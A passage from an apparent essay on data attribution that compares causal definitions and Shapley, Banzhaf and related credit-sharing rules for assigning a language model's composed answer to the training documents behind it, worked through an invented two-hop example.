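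One way out is to drop the extra condition. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) describes Mackie's 1974 theory without it, so that something was a cause if and only if it was an INUS condition. Richard Wright's NESS test, developed for the law from 1985 onwards, also works this way. It counts a condition as a cause if it is a *n*ecessary *e*lement of a *s*ufficient *s*et of conditions that were actually present. A1 passes because it is a necessary element of the sufficient set {A1, B1}, whether or not A2 and A3 were also in the training data. When A and B have no copies, NESS gives the same result as the but-for test.

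NESS may now admit too many causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Billy's throw seems to belong to a sufficient set, but his rock never touched the bottle. A defender of NESS can answer that the set is incomplete, because Billy's throw was sufficient only if the bottle was still whole when his rock arrived, and it was already broken.

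Training may involve similar cases. If the model has already learned the first hop thoroughly from A1, and A2 repeats it later, A2 will change the parameters very little. Like Billy's rock, A2 could have taught the hop but came too late to do much. The function v can't show this, because it depends only on which documents are in the training set. Applying the defence of NESS to A2 would require knowing what the model had already learned when it reached A2.

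### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the but-for test more flexible by applying it under altered circumstances. Their definition of causation describes a situation with variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. Here, there is one variable for each document and one for the answer. The three versions of the definition give different results for A1.

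The original (2001) and updated (2005) versions let us change some of the other variables before we apply the but-for test. If A2 and A3 were absent, the answer would depend on A1, so A1 is a cause. By the same reasoning, all five documents are causes. Both versions also restrict which variables we can change and how, which is why Billy's throw is not a cause once the model has variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

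The update dealt with a problem that could easily arise in training data. Imagine a guidebook that says the designer of the Halden Bridge was born in Tavik, without giving her name. A model could answer from this guidebook alone or from A and B together. Suppose its training data contains A and the guidebook but not B. Under the original definition, A is still a cause, because the answer would depend on A if we added B and removed the guidebook. The updated definition does not count A as a cause, because it requires that the model still give the answer when we make only some of these changes, and the model could not answer if we removed the guidebook without adding B.

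The third version, from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. We can no longer imagine that A2 and A3 were absent, so A1 alone is not a cause. In the simple model used here, the causes are exactly the minimal removal sets, which are groups of documents whose joint removal destroys the answer when removing only some of them would not. {A1, A2, A3} and {B1, B2} are both causes, and A1 is only part of one.

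All three versions agree when there is only one copy of each document, because Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under each of them. The modified version has the advantage of distinguishing documents that the model needs together from documents that can replace each other. A and B are each a cause on their own, while two interchangeable documents form one cause with two members. The original and updated versions count two causes in both cases.

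Halpern's definition makes A1 part of a cause but not a cause itself, which may seem odd. He answers that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under his definition. He also shows that a part can become a full cause if the causal model includes the mechanism. In his example, lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire that either would have started alone. If separate variables record whether the fire came from the lightning only, the match only or both, then the lightning is a cause, because without it the fire would have come from the match only. Someone who cares whether the trained model learned the hop from all three copies or from just two could likewise add variables for this, which would make A1 a cause. Halpern regards this dependence on the chosen variables as a strength. For attribution, it means that two people who choose different variables can apply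 the same definition to the same training run and disagree.

A more serious objection is that the equations leave out something that matters. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, and both conditions hold, so the equation is the same as for two interchangeable documents. Under the original and updated versions, the antidote is a cause of survival, which most people would deny. Under the modified version, it is part of a cause.

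Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls the problem a serious defect and repairs it by adding information about what is normal. A supposed change then counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the actual one, which excludes the case where someone poisons the coffee. Halpern also proves that a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples satisfy. Applying the normality condition to training data would require deciding what a normal collection looks like. For example, having only one article on Osk may be normal, but having only one on Marie Curie is not.

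### Degrees of responsibility

So far each document has been a cause, part of a cause or neither. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead assign it a degree of responsibility, based on the original Halpern–Pearl definition. The degree is 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on the supposed cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so m = 0 and the degree is 1. When the vote is 11 to 0, five others must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so m = 5 and the degree is 1/6.

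The answer "Tavik" depends on A1 only after someone removes A2 and A3. This takes two changes, so each copy of A has a degree of 1/3. The answer depends on B1 after one change, removing B2, so each copy of B has a degree of 1/2. The number of copies of B does not affect A1's degree, because m counts only the changes needed to make A1 decisive.

| Test | A, with one copy of each document | A1, with three copies of A and two of B |
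|---|---|---|
| But-for test | cause | not a cause |
| Enough alone | no | no |
| INUS condition | yes | yes |
| Mackie's fuller claim | cause | not a cause |
| NESS test | cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, original and updated | cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | cause | part of a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 |

The fraction 1/3 for each copy of A measures how robust the answer is, since the model can lose any two copies of A and still answer. Chockler and Halpern make the same inference about a computer program that satisfies a requirement in three separate states, each with a degree of 1/3. They infer that the program can withstand the failure of any two. The fractions are not shares of the credit, because their total can exceed 1. The fractions for the three copies of A add up to 1, as do those for the two copies of B, so the total is 200 per cent again. In the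 11 to 0 vote, the total is 11/6.

The degree also depends on how we describe the situation. Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but a degree of 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle. Pasting documents A2 and A3 into a single file raises A1's degree from 1/3 to 1/2, although the training text is the same. Chockler and Halpern define the degree relative to a given model, and they allow the modeller to exclude unreasonable changes. Excluding the case where Billy's accurate throw misses brings Suzy's degree back to 1/2. Such exclusions narrow the choice of model, but researchers still have to decide what counts as one document.

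Researchers also have to know how many copies there are, which is hard in a collection of billions of documents. When the situation is uncertain, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. They call this average the degree of blame when it concerns what someone believed before acting. A researcher searching training data can use the same average. If the researcher has found A1 and thinks it equally likely that there are no other copies or two others, the expected degree is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 2/3. If the researcher then finds the two others, it falls to 1/3.

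## Rules for splitting the credit

Suppose a developer wants to pay one dollar for the answer "Tavik" and divide it between the owners of documents A and B. The but-for test gives each document full credit, so paying by it would cost two dollars. Paying only for documents that are enough alone would cost nothing. Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied how to divide what players earn together when none of them could earn it alone. Their rules apply to training data if we treat each document as a player and v(S) as what the set S earns.

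The best-known rules start from a document's marginal effect, the change in v when the document is added to a particular training set. They average this effect over many training sets and differ in how much weight they give each set.

### One curve and three rules

We build a training set at random by including each document under comparison, except A, independently with probability t. We then add A and record how much v rises. The average rise over many such sets is g(t). In the Osk example, A raises v by 1 if B is in the set, which happens with probability t, and by 0 otherwise, so g(t) = t.

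As Heidari and colleagues show, three common rules can be read off this curve.

Leave-one-out is g(1), the effect of A when everything else is in the training set. This is the credit that the but-for test gave.

The Banzhaf value is g(½), the plain average of A's marginal effect over all subsets of the other documents. Every subset is equally likely because each of those documents is included with probability ½.

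The Shapley value is the integral of g(t) from 0 to 1, or the average height of the curve. Textbooks usually define it as the average rise in v when a document joins, taken over all orders in which the documents can join one at a time. These definitions are equivalent. If every document arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely. When A arrives at time t, each other document is already there with probability t, so the expected rise in v is g(t). Averaging over A's arrival time gives the integral.

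With two jointly needed documents, the three rules give A credits of 1, ½ and ½. With k jointly needed documents, each makes a difference only if the other k − 1 are present, so g(t) = t<sup>k−1</sup>. The three rules then give each document credits of g(1) = 1, g(½) = 1/2<sup>k−1</sup> and ∫₀¹ g(t) dt = 1/k.

| Jointly needed documents | Leave-one-out, each | Banzhaf, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, total |
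|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 5/16 |

The Shapley values always add up to 1, and the leave-one-out credits add up to k. The Banzhaf total is 1 for two documents but shrinks as the number of hops grows, because a random half of the collection rarely contains all the other hops.

The rules assign the same credit in the first row. Document C, the only one that states the year the bridge opened, raises the score by 1 whatever else is in the training set, so its curve is flat. The rules can assign a document different credit only if its average effect changes with t.

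The shares also depend on what counts as a player. The model can't combine the hops without the enabling data. If we add that data as a single player, there are three jointly needed players, and the Shapley value of A falls from ½ to ⅓, even though A and the model haven't changed.

### Scarce hops and extra copies

Now suppose there are a copies of document A and b copies of document B, any one of which is enough to teach its hop. A copy of A makes a difference only if no other copy of A is present and at least one copy of B is. Its curve is therefore

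g(t) = (1 − t)<sup>a−1</sup> × [1 − (1 − t)<sup>b</sup>].

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value of one copy of A, 1/a − 1/(a + b) = b/(a(a + b)). The a copies together get b/(a + b), and by the same reasoning the b copies of B together get a/(a + b), so the hop with fewer copies gets more of the credit.

We can see why by considering the documents in random order. The model can first answer when the second hop arrives. If the first document is a copy of B, the first copy of A completes the pair and gets all the credit. This happens with probability b/(a + b), so the copies of A together receive that share of the credit. Each copy's degree of responsibility, by contrast, depended only on the number of copies of its own hop.

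With three copies of A and two of B, there are 16 subsets of the documents other than A1. Adding A1 gives the model the answer in three of them, {B1}, {B2} and {B1, B2}, so A1's Banzhaf value is 3/16. Adding B1 gives the model the answer in seven of the 16 subsets without B1, those with at least one copy of A but not B2, so B1's value is 7/16.

| Rule | Each copy of A | Each copy of B | All copies of A | All copies of B | Total |
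|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.1875 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.875 | 1.4375 |
| Shapley | 0.133 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Both averages avoid the zeros of leave-one-out because they also include smaller training sets, where some copies are missing. For example, the average effect of a copy of A falls from about 0.25 at t = ¼ to 0.06 at t = ¾ and 0 at t = 1.

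Scarcity can give one page nearly all the credit. If one obscure page names the bridge's designer and 999 pages give her birthplace, the obscure page has a Shapley value of 0.999, and the others share the remaining 0.001. Under the but-for test, too, only the obscure page matters, since the model could lose any one of the 999 and still answer. This split may seem unfair to whoever first established the birthplace, whose page gets about a millionth of the credit.

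Duplicating a document can lower the total credit for its hop. With one copy of each, A and B get ½ each. Under the Shapley value, the total for A falls to ⅓ with two copies of A and ¼ with three. The Banzhaf total for A stays at ½ with two copies, then falls to ⅜ with three. With 30 interchangeable wordings of each hop, as in the experiment on invented couples, each wording would have a Shapley value of 1/60 but a Banzhaf value of about two in a billion, because a random half of the data would almost certainly contain another wording of the same hop.

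An owner who holds the only copy of A therefore loses by publishing it twice, but an owner can gain when other people also hold copies. For example, if three people each own one copy of A and two others each own one copy of B, the owners of A get 0.4 in total. If one of them publishes a second copy, that total falls to 0.333, but that owner's share rises from 0.133 to 0.167 because they now hold two of the four copies. The other two owners of A drop from 0.133 to 0.083 each, and the owners of B rise from 0.3 to 0.333 each. A developer who knows who owns each document can remove this incentive by treating each owner's documents as a single player.

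### Splits that no group of owners would reject

The core, another idea from game theory, tests whether the owners would accept a split, which averaging doesn't do. A split of the whole credit is in the core if every group of documents gets at least what it could earn without the others. Otherwise, some group of owners could do better by withdrawing their documents and selling them for a model trained on them alone.

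With one copy of A and one of B, neither owner can earn anything alone, so the core contains every split, from everything for A's owner to everything for B's. The owners still have to bargain over which split to choose.

With one copy of A and nine of B, the only split that remains gives A the whole dollar. The pair {A, B1} can produce the answer by itself, so it must get the whole dollar, which leaves nothing for B2 to B9. The same reasoning applied to {A, B2} leaves nothing for B1. If the owner of B1 asked for ten cents, the owner of A could turn to the owner of B2, who would accept nine, and the undercutting would continue until the B owners got nothing.

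With three copies of A and two of B, the core is empty, meaning that no split gives every group at least what it could earn on its own. The pairs {A1, B1} and {A2, B2} could each earn a dollar, but there is only one dollar to divide.

The three results follow from how the core divides credit for answers scored 0 or 1. If the model still answers without a document, the remaining documents could earn full credit on their own, so that document must get nothing. Only documents that pass the but-for test can therefore receive credit, and if none passes, the core is empty.

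The Shapley value need not lie in the core. With one A and nine Bs, it gives A 0.9 and each copy of B 1/90, or about 0.011. The owners of A and B1 together get about 0.911, but they could get the full dollar if they left. A developer who wants the agreement to hold may therefore prefer to pay the owner of A everything. A developer who wants people to keep publishing independent accounts of the same fact has a reason to pay the owners of B something, as happens under the Shapley value.

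### The axioms and how well they fit documents

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) states for training data.

The dummy axiom says that if a document changes the score by the same amount whatever else is present, its credit must equal that amount, so a document that never changes the score gets nothing. This is hard to object to, and it gives document C its full credit for the opening year. Redundant documents can still receive credit under this axiom. Removing A1 from the full training set changes nothing, for example, but A1 does affect the score in some other training sets.

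Symmetry requires equal credit for two documents that could replace each other in every training set without changing the score. This rules out assigning credit by length, age or effort. If A2 is a plagiarised copy of A1, the two get the same credit, because v depends only on what the model learns from each. An owner who cares about originality would want credit to depend on other information as well. A and B also get equal credit when there is one copy of each, even though they state different facts, because either alone gives a score of 0 and both together give 1.

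Linearity requires that if a score is the sum of separate scores, a document's credit is the sum of its credits for each. Suppose the developer also pays $1 for the answer to "Where was Mira Osk born?", which needs only B. Under the Shapley value, A and B each earn $0.50 for the composed answer and B earns another $1 for the direct one, so A earns $0.50 in total and B earns $1.50. Adding credits this way makes sense when customers pay for each answer. It is less natural when they pay a subscription, because they may value a model that answers both questions at more or less than the combined value of the separate answers.

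Without linearity, the other conditions would also allow a rule that divides the total equally among all documents that ever make a difference. This rule gives nothing to irrelevant documents, treats interchangeable ones alike and pays out exactly the total. With three copies of A and two of B, each document would get 0.2, so the A copies would get 0.6 and the B copies 0.4, the reverse of their Shapley totals. The rule violates linearity because its payments depend on whether the developer scores questions together or separately. On the two questions about Osk, it would pay A and B one dollar each if the developer scored them together, but $0.50 and $1.50 if the developer scored them separately.

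Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the total, which here is v with all the documents minus v with none. Wang and Jia call this the most controversial axiom and repeat two arguments against it from earlier work. First, a model's score is often not an amount of money, so there may be nothing to divide. Second, many uses of these values need only a ranking, which stays the same if we multiply every value by a positive constant. Both arguments are good for finding bad data, but neither applies when a developer has one dollar to pay out.

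Game theorists call the rules that satisfy the first three axioms semivalues. Each is a weighted average of marginal effects, with weights that depend only on how many other documents are present. Leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are all semivalues, so many rules remain possible unless efficiency is also required. Dividing the Banzhaf values by their total restores efficiency but breaks linearity, because each question then has its own divisor. With three As and two Bs, this gives each A 0.130 and each B 0.304, very close to the Shapley values.

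In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) wrongly claim that any rule satisfying their three fairness conditions, which leave out efficiency, must be the Shapley value multiplied by some constant. The Banzhaf value satisfies all three, but it gives a copy of A 3/7 as much credit as a copy of B, while the Shapley value gives it 4/9 as much, so neither is a multiple of the other. The uniqueness result holds once efficiency is added as a condition.

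### Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to the examples or sources that a model learned from. Jia, Dao and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), proposed using the Shapley value to share profits among data contributors and to set compensation after data breaches. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

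Computing exact values requires v for every subset of the data. Five documents have 32 subsets, but 50 have more than a quadrillion. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the sources. For each order, they add one source at a time, retrain, and record the change in performance. They then average each source's changes over all the sampled orders. They also stop partway through an order once performance is close enough to that of the full data, and give every remaining source a change of zero.

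Stopping early does no harm when the score measures a single composed answer, because the score stays at 0 until both hops are present and then reaches its final value at once. But if the score is average accuracy on 1,000 questions, this answer contributes only 0.001, so the procedure may stop before the second hop is added and miss the joint effect. Ghorbani and Zou justify stopping early by observing that additional data usually matters less as a training set grows. Jointly needed documents are an exception, because document A matters more once document B is present.

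In Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, inspecting training examples from the lowest Shapley value upward found mislabelled ones sooner than inspecting them in leave-one-out order. On two of the three models, leave-one-out was about as good as inspecting at random. Ghorbani and Zou also treated each of 22 British health centres as one source of patient records. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning its records made the model worse on average. They suspect this was because age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not differ significantly between Nottingham patients with and without the disease. These experiments test whether the values help people find good or bad data for image and medical classifiers, but not how well they split credit for a fact composed from two documents.

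Wang and Jia found that the values can be very unstable. They trained neural networks on images with five random seeds and computed the values of 20 images, five of them mislabelled. The rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The rankings differed because randomness in training changed the measured performance by more than a single image did.

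The Data Banzhaf paper proposes the Banzhaf value instead, partly because every training run can be used to estimate the value of every document. If each sampled training set has a 50% chance of including any given document, the Banzhaf value of A is the average score of the sets with A minus the average score of the sets without it. In the Osk example, sets with A score ½ on average and sets without A score 0, so A's Banzhaf value is ½.

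Wang and Jia also prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest "safety margin" of all semivalues, meaning the amount of noise the scores can contain before any clearly distinguishable pair of documents changes places in the ranking. A pair is clearly distinguishable if one document outperforms the other on average at every size of training set, including when each is added to an empty set. For a composed fact in its idealised form, no document achieves anything when added to an empty set, so no pair qualifies and the theorem gives no guarantee. The Banzhaf value may still be more stable in practice, but that would need a separate test for composed facts.

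### Valuing data within one training run

These methods all retrain a model on many subsets of the data, which takes too much computation for large language models. They also measure the value of data for a training procedure in general, not for a particular trained model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* addresses both problems with a method called In-Run Data Shapley.

Training consists of many small updates, each based on a batch of examples. For each update, the method considers how the loss on a chosen text would have changed if the update had used only some of the batch. The examples in the batch are the players, and the Shapley value divides the change in loss among them. Linearity allows an example's values to be added over all the updates that used it, and efficiency means that the values of all examples then add up to the total fall in loss during training, apart from approximation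 error.

The method relies on each update being small enough to approximate, so it doesn't have to try out subsets of the batch. In the simplest approximation, an example's value for one update is proportional to the dot product of the gradients for the training example and the chosen text. The value is positive when learning from the example also lowers the loss on the text. A finer approximation adds a term for how the example interacts with the rest of the batch. If the batch contains many similar copies, this term lowers the value of each, so that they share the credit. With enough memory, the fastest version takes no longer than ordinary training.

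In tests with GPT-2, a small language model, about 16 per cent of the training data had negative values, and training without that data was faster and gave better results. Training text also had substantial value for a complete rewrite of it on the same topic.

In the Osk example, A and B achieve something only together. The simplest approximation can't represent this because it is additive within each update. The finer one can, but only if A and B are in the same batch. Otherwise they are never players in the same game and can affect each other only through the state of the model, which makes the credit depend on training order. Each update also starts from the parameters the real run reached with all the data, so the method never evaluates a model trained without A from the start. Its values are therefore not the Shapley values of v, even though they satisfy the same axioms within each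 update.

### Whether joint causes have true shares

A more basic objection applies to every rule so far. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that causes have no quantitative shares in an event when they interact to produce it. In his example, if two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to decide who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Nor can we say how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

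Document C has the same effect whether or not the others are in the training data. The effects of documents A and B depend on each other.

Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, describes a case where we can tell which cause contributes more. Gravity and electricity may both accelerate a particle. One law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and a third gives the acceleration each force produces, so a physicist can calculate the two parts separately and then combine them. The answer "Tavik" has no such parts, because neither document alone does anything to produce it.

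Writing about genes and environment, Lewontin objected to the usual way around the problem, which is to divide up the variation in a population instead of the causes of one individual's height. The result depends on which genes and environments are common in that population, which is why the two farmers disagreed about yellow shanks. For training data, suppose half of a developer's training sets contain A and 90 per cent contain B, independently. A standard analysis of variance then assigns 82 per cent of the variation in the score to A and 9 per cent to B, while the last 9 per cent belongs to neither alone. If B is in half of the sets and A in 90 per cent, the figures for A and B swap, even though v is the same in both cases.

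The Banzhaf and Shapley values avoid this instability by fixing the mix of training sets in advance. The Banzhaf value includes each document with probability ½, and the Shapley value gives equal weight to every inclusion probability t from 0 to 1. So two people who apply the same rule to the same v get the same numbers. But no developer trains on such a mix, and nothing in the model makes one value of t correct. A Shapley value of ½ for A therefore can't show that half of the answer came from A.

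In Lewontin's view, biologists should study the whole table that links genes and environments to their results. The counterpart for training data is v, which gives the effect of any change to the documents. Anyone who knows v can learn nothing more from the shares about the effects of removing data.

One can still defend a split as a convention. Business partners often divide a profit that neither could have made alone, and their contract can be fair without measuring how much of it each partner caused. The owners of A and B can likewise agree that the payments should add up to the full dollar and that documents with interchangeable effects should earn the same amount. Those two conditions give each owner half, without assuming that either document has a hidden share of the credit. Jia and colleagues similarly present the Shapley value as a payoff scheme with properties that people want.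 On this view, the axioms are terms of an agreement, and an owner who rejects one of them has a reason to reject the split.

The reply is weaker when people treat the numbers as discovered facts and base a moral or legal claim on them. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* argues from the measured contributions of rewritten texts that some data owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't closely resemble their work. A measured effect may support paying them something, but justifying the amount also requires showing that this way of dividing the effect is fair. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes to base partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution. If Lewontin is right about joint causes, that proposal also needs a convention for dividing the contribution, and the convention has to be defended on moral grounds.

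Different purposes also favour different conventions. With three copies of A and two of B, the Shapley value gives the A copies 40 cents of the dollar, and an equal split among the documents gives them 60. A developer could also give each hop 50 cents and divide it among the copies, which gives each A about 17 cents and each B 25. Paying every document equally rewards people for publishing more copies, while the Shapley value rewards them for supplying the scarcer hop. Splitting by hop first keeps extra copies of one hop from changing the other's share, but someone has to decide which documents state the same fact. All three rules use up the dollar and treat copies alike, but none predicts the effect of removing a document. The model would answer just as well without A1, yet its owner would receive about 13, 17 or 20 cents, depending on the rule.

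## Interaction terms and the scale they are measured on

The Shapley value gives documents A and B half the credit each for "Tavik". It also gives half each to two interchangeable articles that state Marie Curie's birthplace. But removing one document destroys the first answer and leaves the second unchanged, so equal shares can hide opposite situations. The two cases differ in their interaction term, which is the part of a joint effect that is left after we subtract the separate effects. For two documents, it is

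v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅),

where AB means that both documents are in the training set and ∅ means that neither is.

| Pair of documents | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, for "Tavik" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two articles on Curie, for "Warsaw" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C and A, for the year the bridge opened | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula also equals [v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(∅)], the marginal effect of A with B present minus its marginal effect with B absent. The term is therefore positive when each document makes the other more useful and negative when each makes the other less useful.

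The interaction term can change depending on which other documents are in the training set. With three copies of A and two of B, the interaction between A1 and B1 is +1 if the other three documents are absent and 0 if any of them is present. A1 and A2 don't interact unless a copy of B is present, because neither has any effect without one. With B1 present and A3 absent, their interaction is −1.

### Writing v as a sum of products

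Interaction terms for larger groups come from rewriting v. For two documents,

v = c<sub>∅</sub> + c<sub>A</sub>z<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>z<sub>B</sub> + c<sub>AB</sub>z<sub>A</sub>z<sub>B</sub>,

with z defined as before. With neither document, only the constant remains, so c<sub>∅</sub> = v(∅). With A alone, c<sub>A</sub> must make up the difference, v(A) − v(∅), and likewise for B. With both, c<sub>AB</sub> must supply whatever is still missing, which is the interaction term.

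The same procedure works for any number of documents. The coefficient of a group is its score minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it, including the constant. Each step leaves only one possible number, and Heidari and colleagues prove that every outcome function has exactly one expansion of this kind. The coefficient of a group S is

c<sub>S</sub> = Σ<sub>R⊆S</sub> (−1)<sup>|S|−|R|</sup> v(R),

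where the sum runs over all subsets R of S, and |S| is the number of documents in S. Mathematicians call these numbers Möbius coefficients, and game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends.

For a three-hop example, suppose document D says the river Velm runs through Tavik, and we ask which river runs through the birthplace of the bridge's designer. The model needs A, B and D, so v = z<sub>A</sub>z<sub>B</sub>z<sub>D</sub>, and only the three-way term has a nonzero coefficient. Someone who tested every pair with the third document left out would find no interaction.

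Copies make the expansion much longer. For the two articles on Curie, the expansion is z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>. With three copies of A and two of B, it has 21 terms.

| Documents in the product | Number of terms | Coefficient of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 |

The six pairs are the minimal sufficient sets, and the other terms correct for counting the same answer more than once. The coefficients sum to 6 − 9 + 5 − 1 = 1, which is the score with all five documents. Heidari and colleagues call the size of the largest group with a nonzero coefficient the interaction degree. The degree is 2 for the original A and B but 5 here, although the question still has two hops. With 30 interchangeable wordings of each hop, the degree would be 60 and the expansion would have more than a billion billion terms. A high-order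 term can therefore come from repetition as well as from reasoning with many hops.

The expansion also gives a quick way to calculate the Shapley value. If the documents are added in random order, a product with coefficient c stays at 0 until its last member is added, and that member gets all of c. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share of c on average. A document's Shapley value is the sum of its shares in all the products it belongs to.

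For A1, these products are two pairs, five trios, four groups of four and the group of five. Its Shapley value is 2/2 − 5/3 + 4/4 − 1/5 = 2/15, or 0.133, as before. The Shapley value does not show which interactions produced it. A share of ½ can come from a pair with a coefficient of +1, or from a document whose own coefficient of +1 is reduced by half of the −1 coefficient it shares with its duplicate.

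### One number for each pair

Billions of coefficients are too many to read, so several indices summarize them with one number per document and one per pair. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction term over different training sets. *An interaction index for multichoice games* traces the general form of the Shapley interaction index to work by Grabisch in 1997 and its axioms to Grabisch and Roubens in 1999. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed an alternative that averages the same term with different weights.

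In the river question, the interaction term for A and B is 1 if D is present and 0 if it is absent, so each index is the probability it assigns to D being present. The Shapley interaction index treats A and B as a single player and puts the players in random order. D comes before the pair half the time, so the index is ½. The Shapley–Taylor index puts all three documents in random order and counts D as present only if it comes before both A and B, which happens a third of the time, so the index is ⅓.

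The three pairs total 1½ under the first index and 1 under the second. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that with n jointly needed documents, the pairs total n/2 under the Shapley interaction index but always 1 under Shapley–Taylor. They see the growing total as a flaw because the score being explained stays at 1. Subtracting half of each document's pair terms from its Shapley value would make the terms sum to 1, but each document would then get ⅓ − ½ = −⅙. They object that such corrections can give a single effect the wrong sign. No document ever lowers the score in this example, so −⅙ has the wrong sign here.

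In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) derive the same −⅙ and ½ by a different method and defend these values. Their index assigns documents and pairs the numbers that best reproduce v across all training sets, while exactly matching the scores of the empty and full sets.

| Index | Each document | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, with Shapley values | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
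| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

The true score is 0 with one or two of the documents and 1 with all three. The Shapley–Taylor numbers add up to 0 for one document and ⅓ for two. The Faith-Shap numbers add up to −⅙ for one and ⅙ for two, which halves the total squared error. The −⅙ for a single document corrects the fit and isn't evidence that the document does harm.

Tsai and colleagues mainly object that Shapley–Taylor measures each document's separate effect only against an empty set. In their example, a task needs at least two people, each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.2 through friction, so a team of five earns 3 and a team of eleven earns nothing. With eleven people available, the Shapley–Taylor index is 0 for every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 per person and −0.19 per pair, much closer to the values used to build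 the payoff. The empty set is a less misleading starting point for an idealised composed fact, because each document has no effect alone.

Interactions can also cancel out in any average over training sets. Suppose a model can answer from any two of three clues. Any two of them have an interaction of +1 if the third is absent and −1 if it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally and gives 0, while Shapley–Taylor gives ⅓. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the 0 counterintuitive because no clue works alone. The average is correct, but documents that never affect each other would also get 0. The Möbius coefficients differ between the two cases, since for these clues they are +1 for each pair and −2 for the trio.

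Choosing between the indices partly means choosing between axioms. All three satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity. Adding efficiency leaves only the Shapley value for individual documents but, as Tsai and colleagues note, many possible indices for pairs. Each index therefore needs a further condition, and the Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency.

### The same four scores on different scales

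So far, v has been 0 or 1. Suppose instead that v is the probability of the answer "Tavik", and that averages over many training runs give the values in the first column below.

| Documents included | Probability | Log probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| A alone | 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.94 |
| B alone | 0.04 | −3.22 | −3.18 |
| A and B | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
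| **Interaction** | **0.12** | **0** | **0.14** |

Logarithms are natural, and the odds are the probability of the answer divided by the probability of all other answers. On the probability scale, A adds 0.04 without B and 0.16 with B, so the interaction is positive. But A multiplies the probability by five in both cases, so it adds the same amount to the log probability with or without B, and the interaction on that scale is 0.

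The interaction changes sign on a fourth scale, the average number of attempts needed to get the answer "Tavik". This average is 1 divided by the probability, which gives 100 attempts with neither document, 20 with A, 25 with B and 5 with both. Document A saves 80 attempts without B but only 20 with it. Each document therefore reduces the number of attempts the other saves, and the interaction is −60.

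The model can combine the documents even though the interaction is 0 in log probability. Suppose it writes out its reasoning, and A raises the probability of writing "Osk" from 0.1 to 0.5. B raises the probability of then writing "Tavik" from 0.1 to 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives the four probabilities in the table. The model uses both hops in sequence, but the documents' effects add exactly in log probability because each document improves a different step.

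Scoring answers as right or wrong can create an interaction from the same numbers. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer, and a wrong city has a probability of 0.15 whichever documents are present. The model then answers correctly only when both A and B are present, so the interaction is +1.

### Which interactions survive a change of scale

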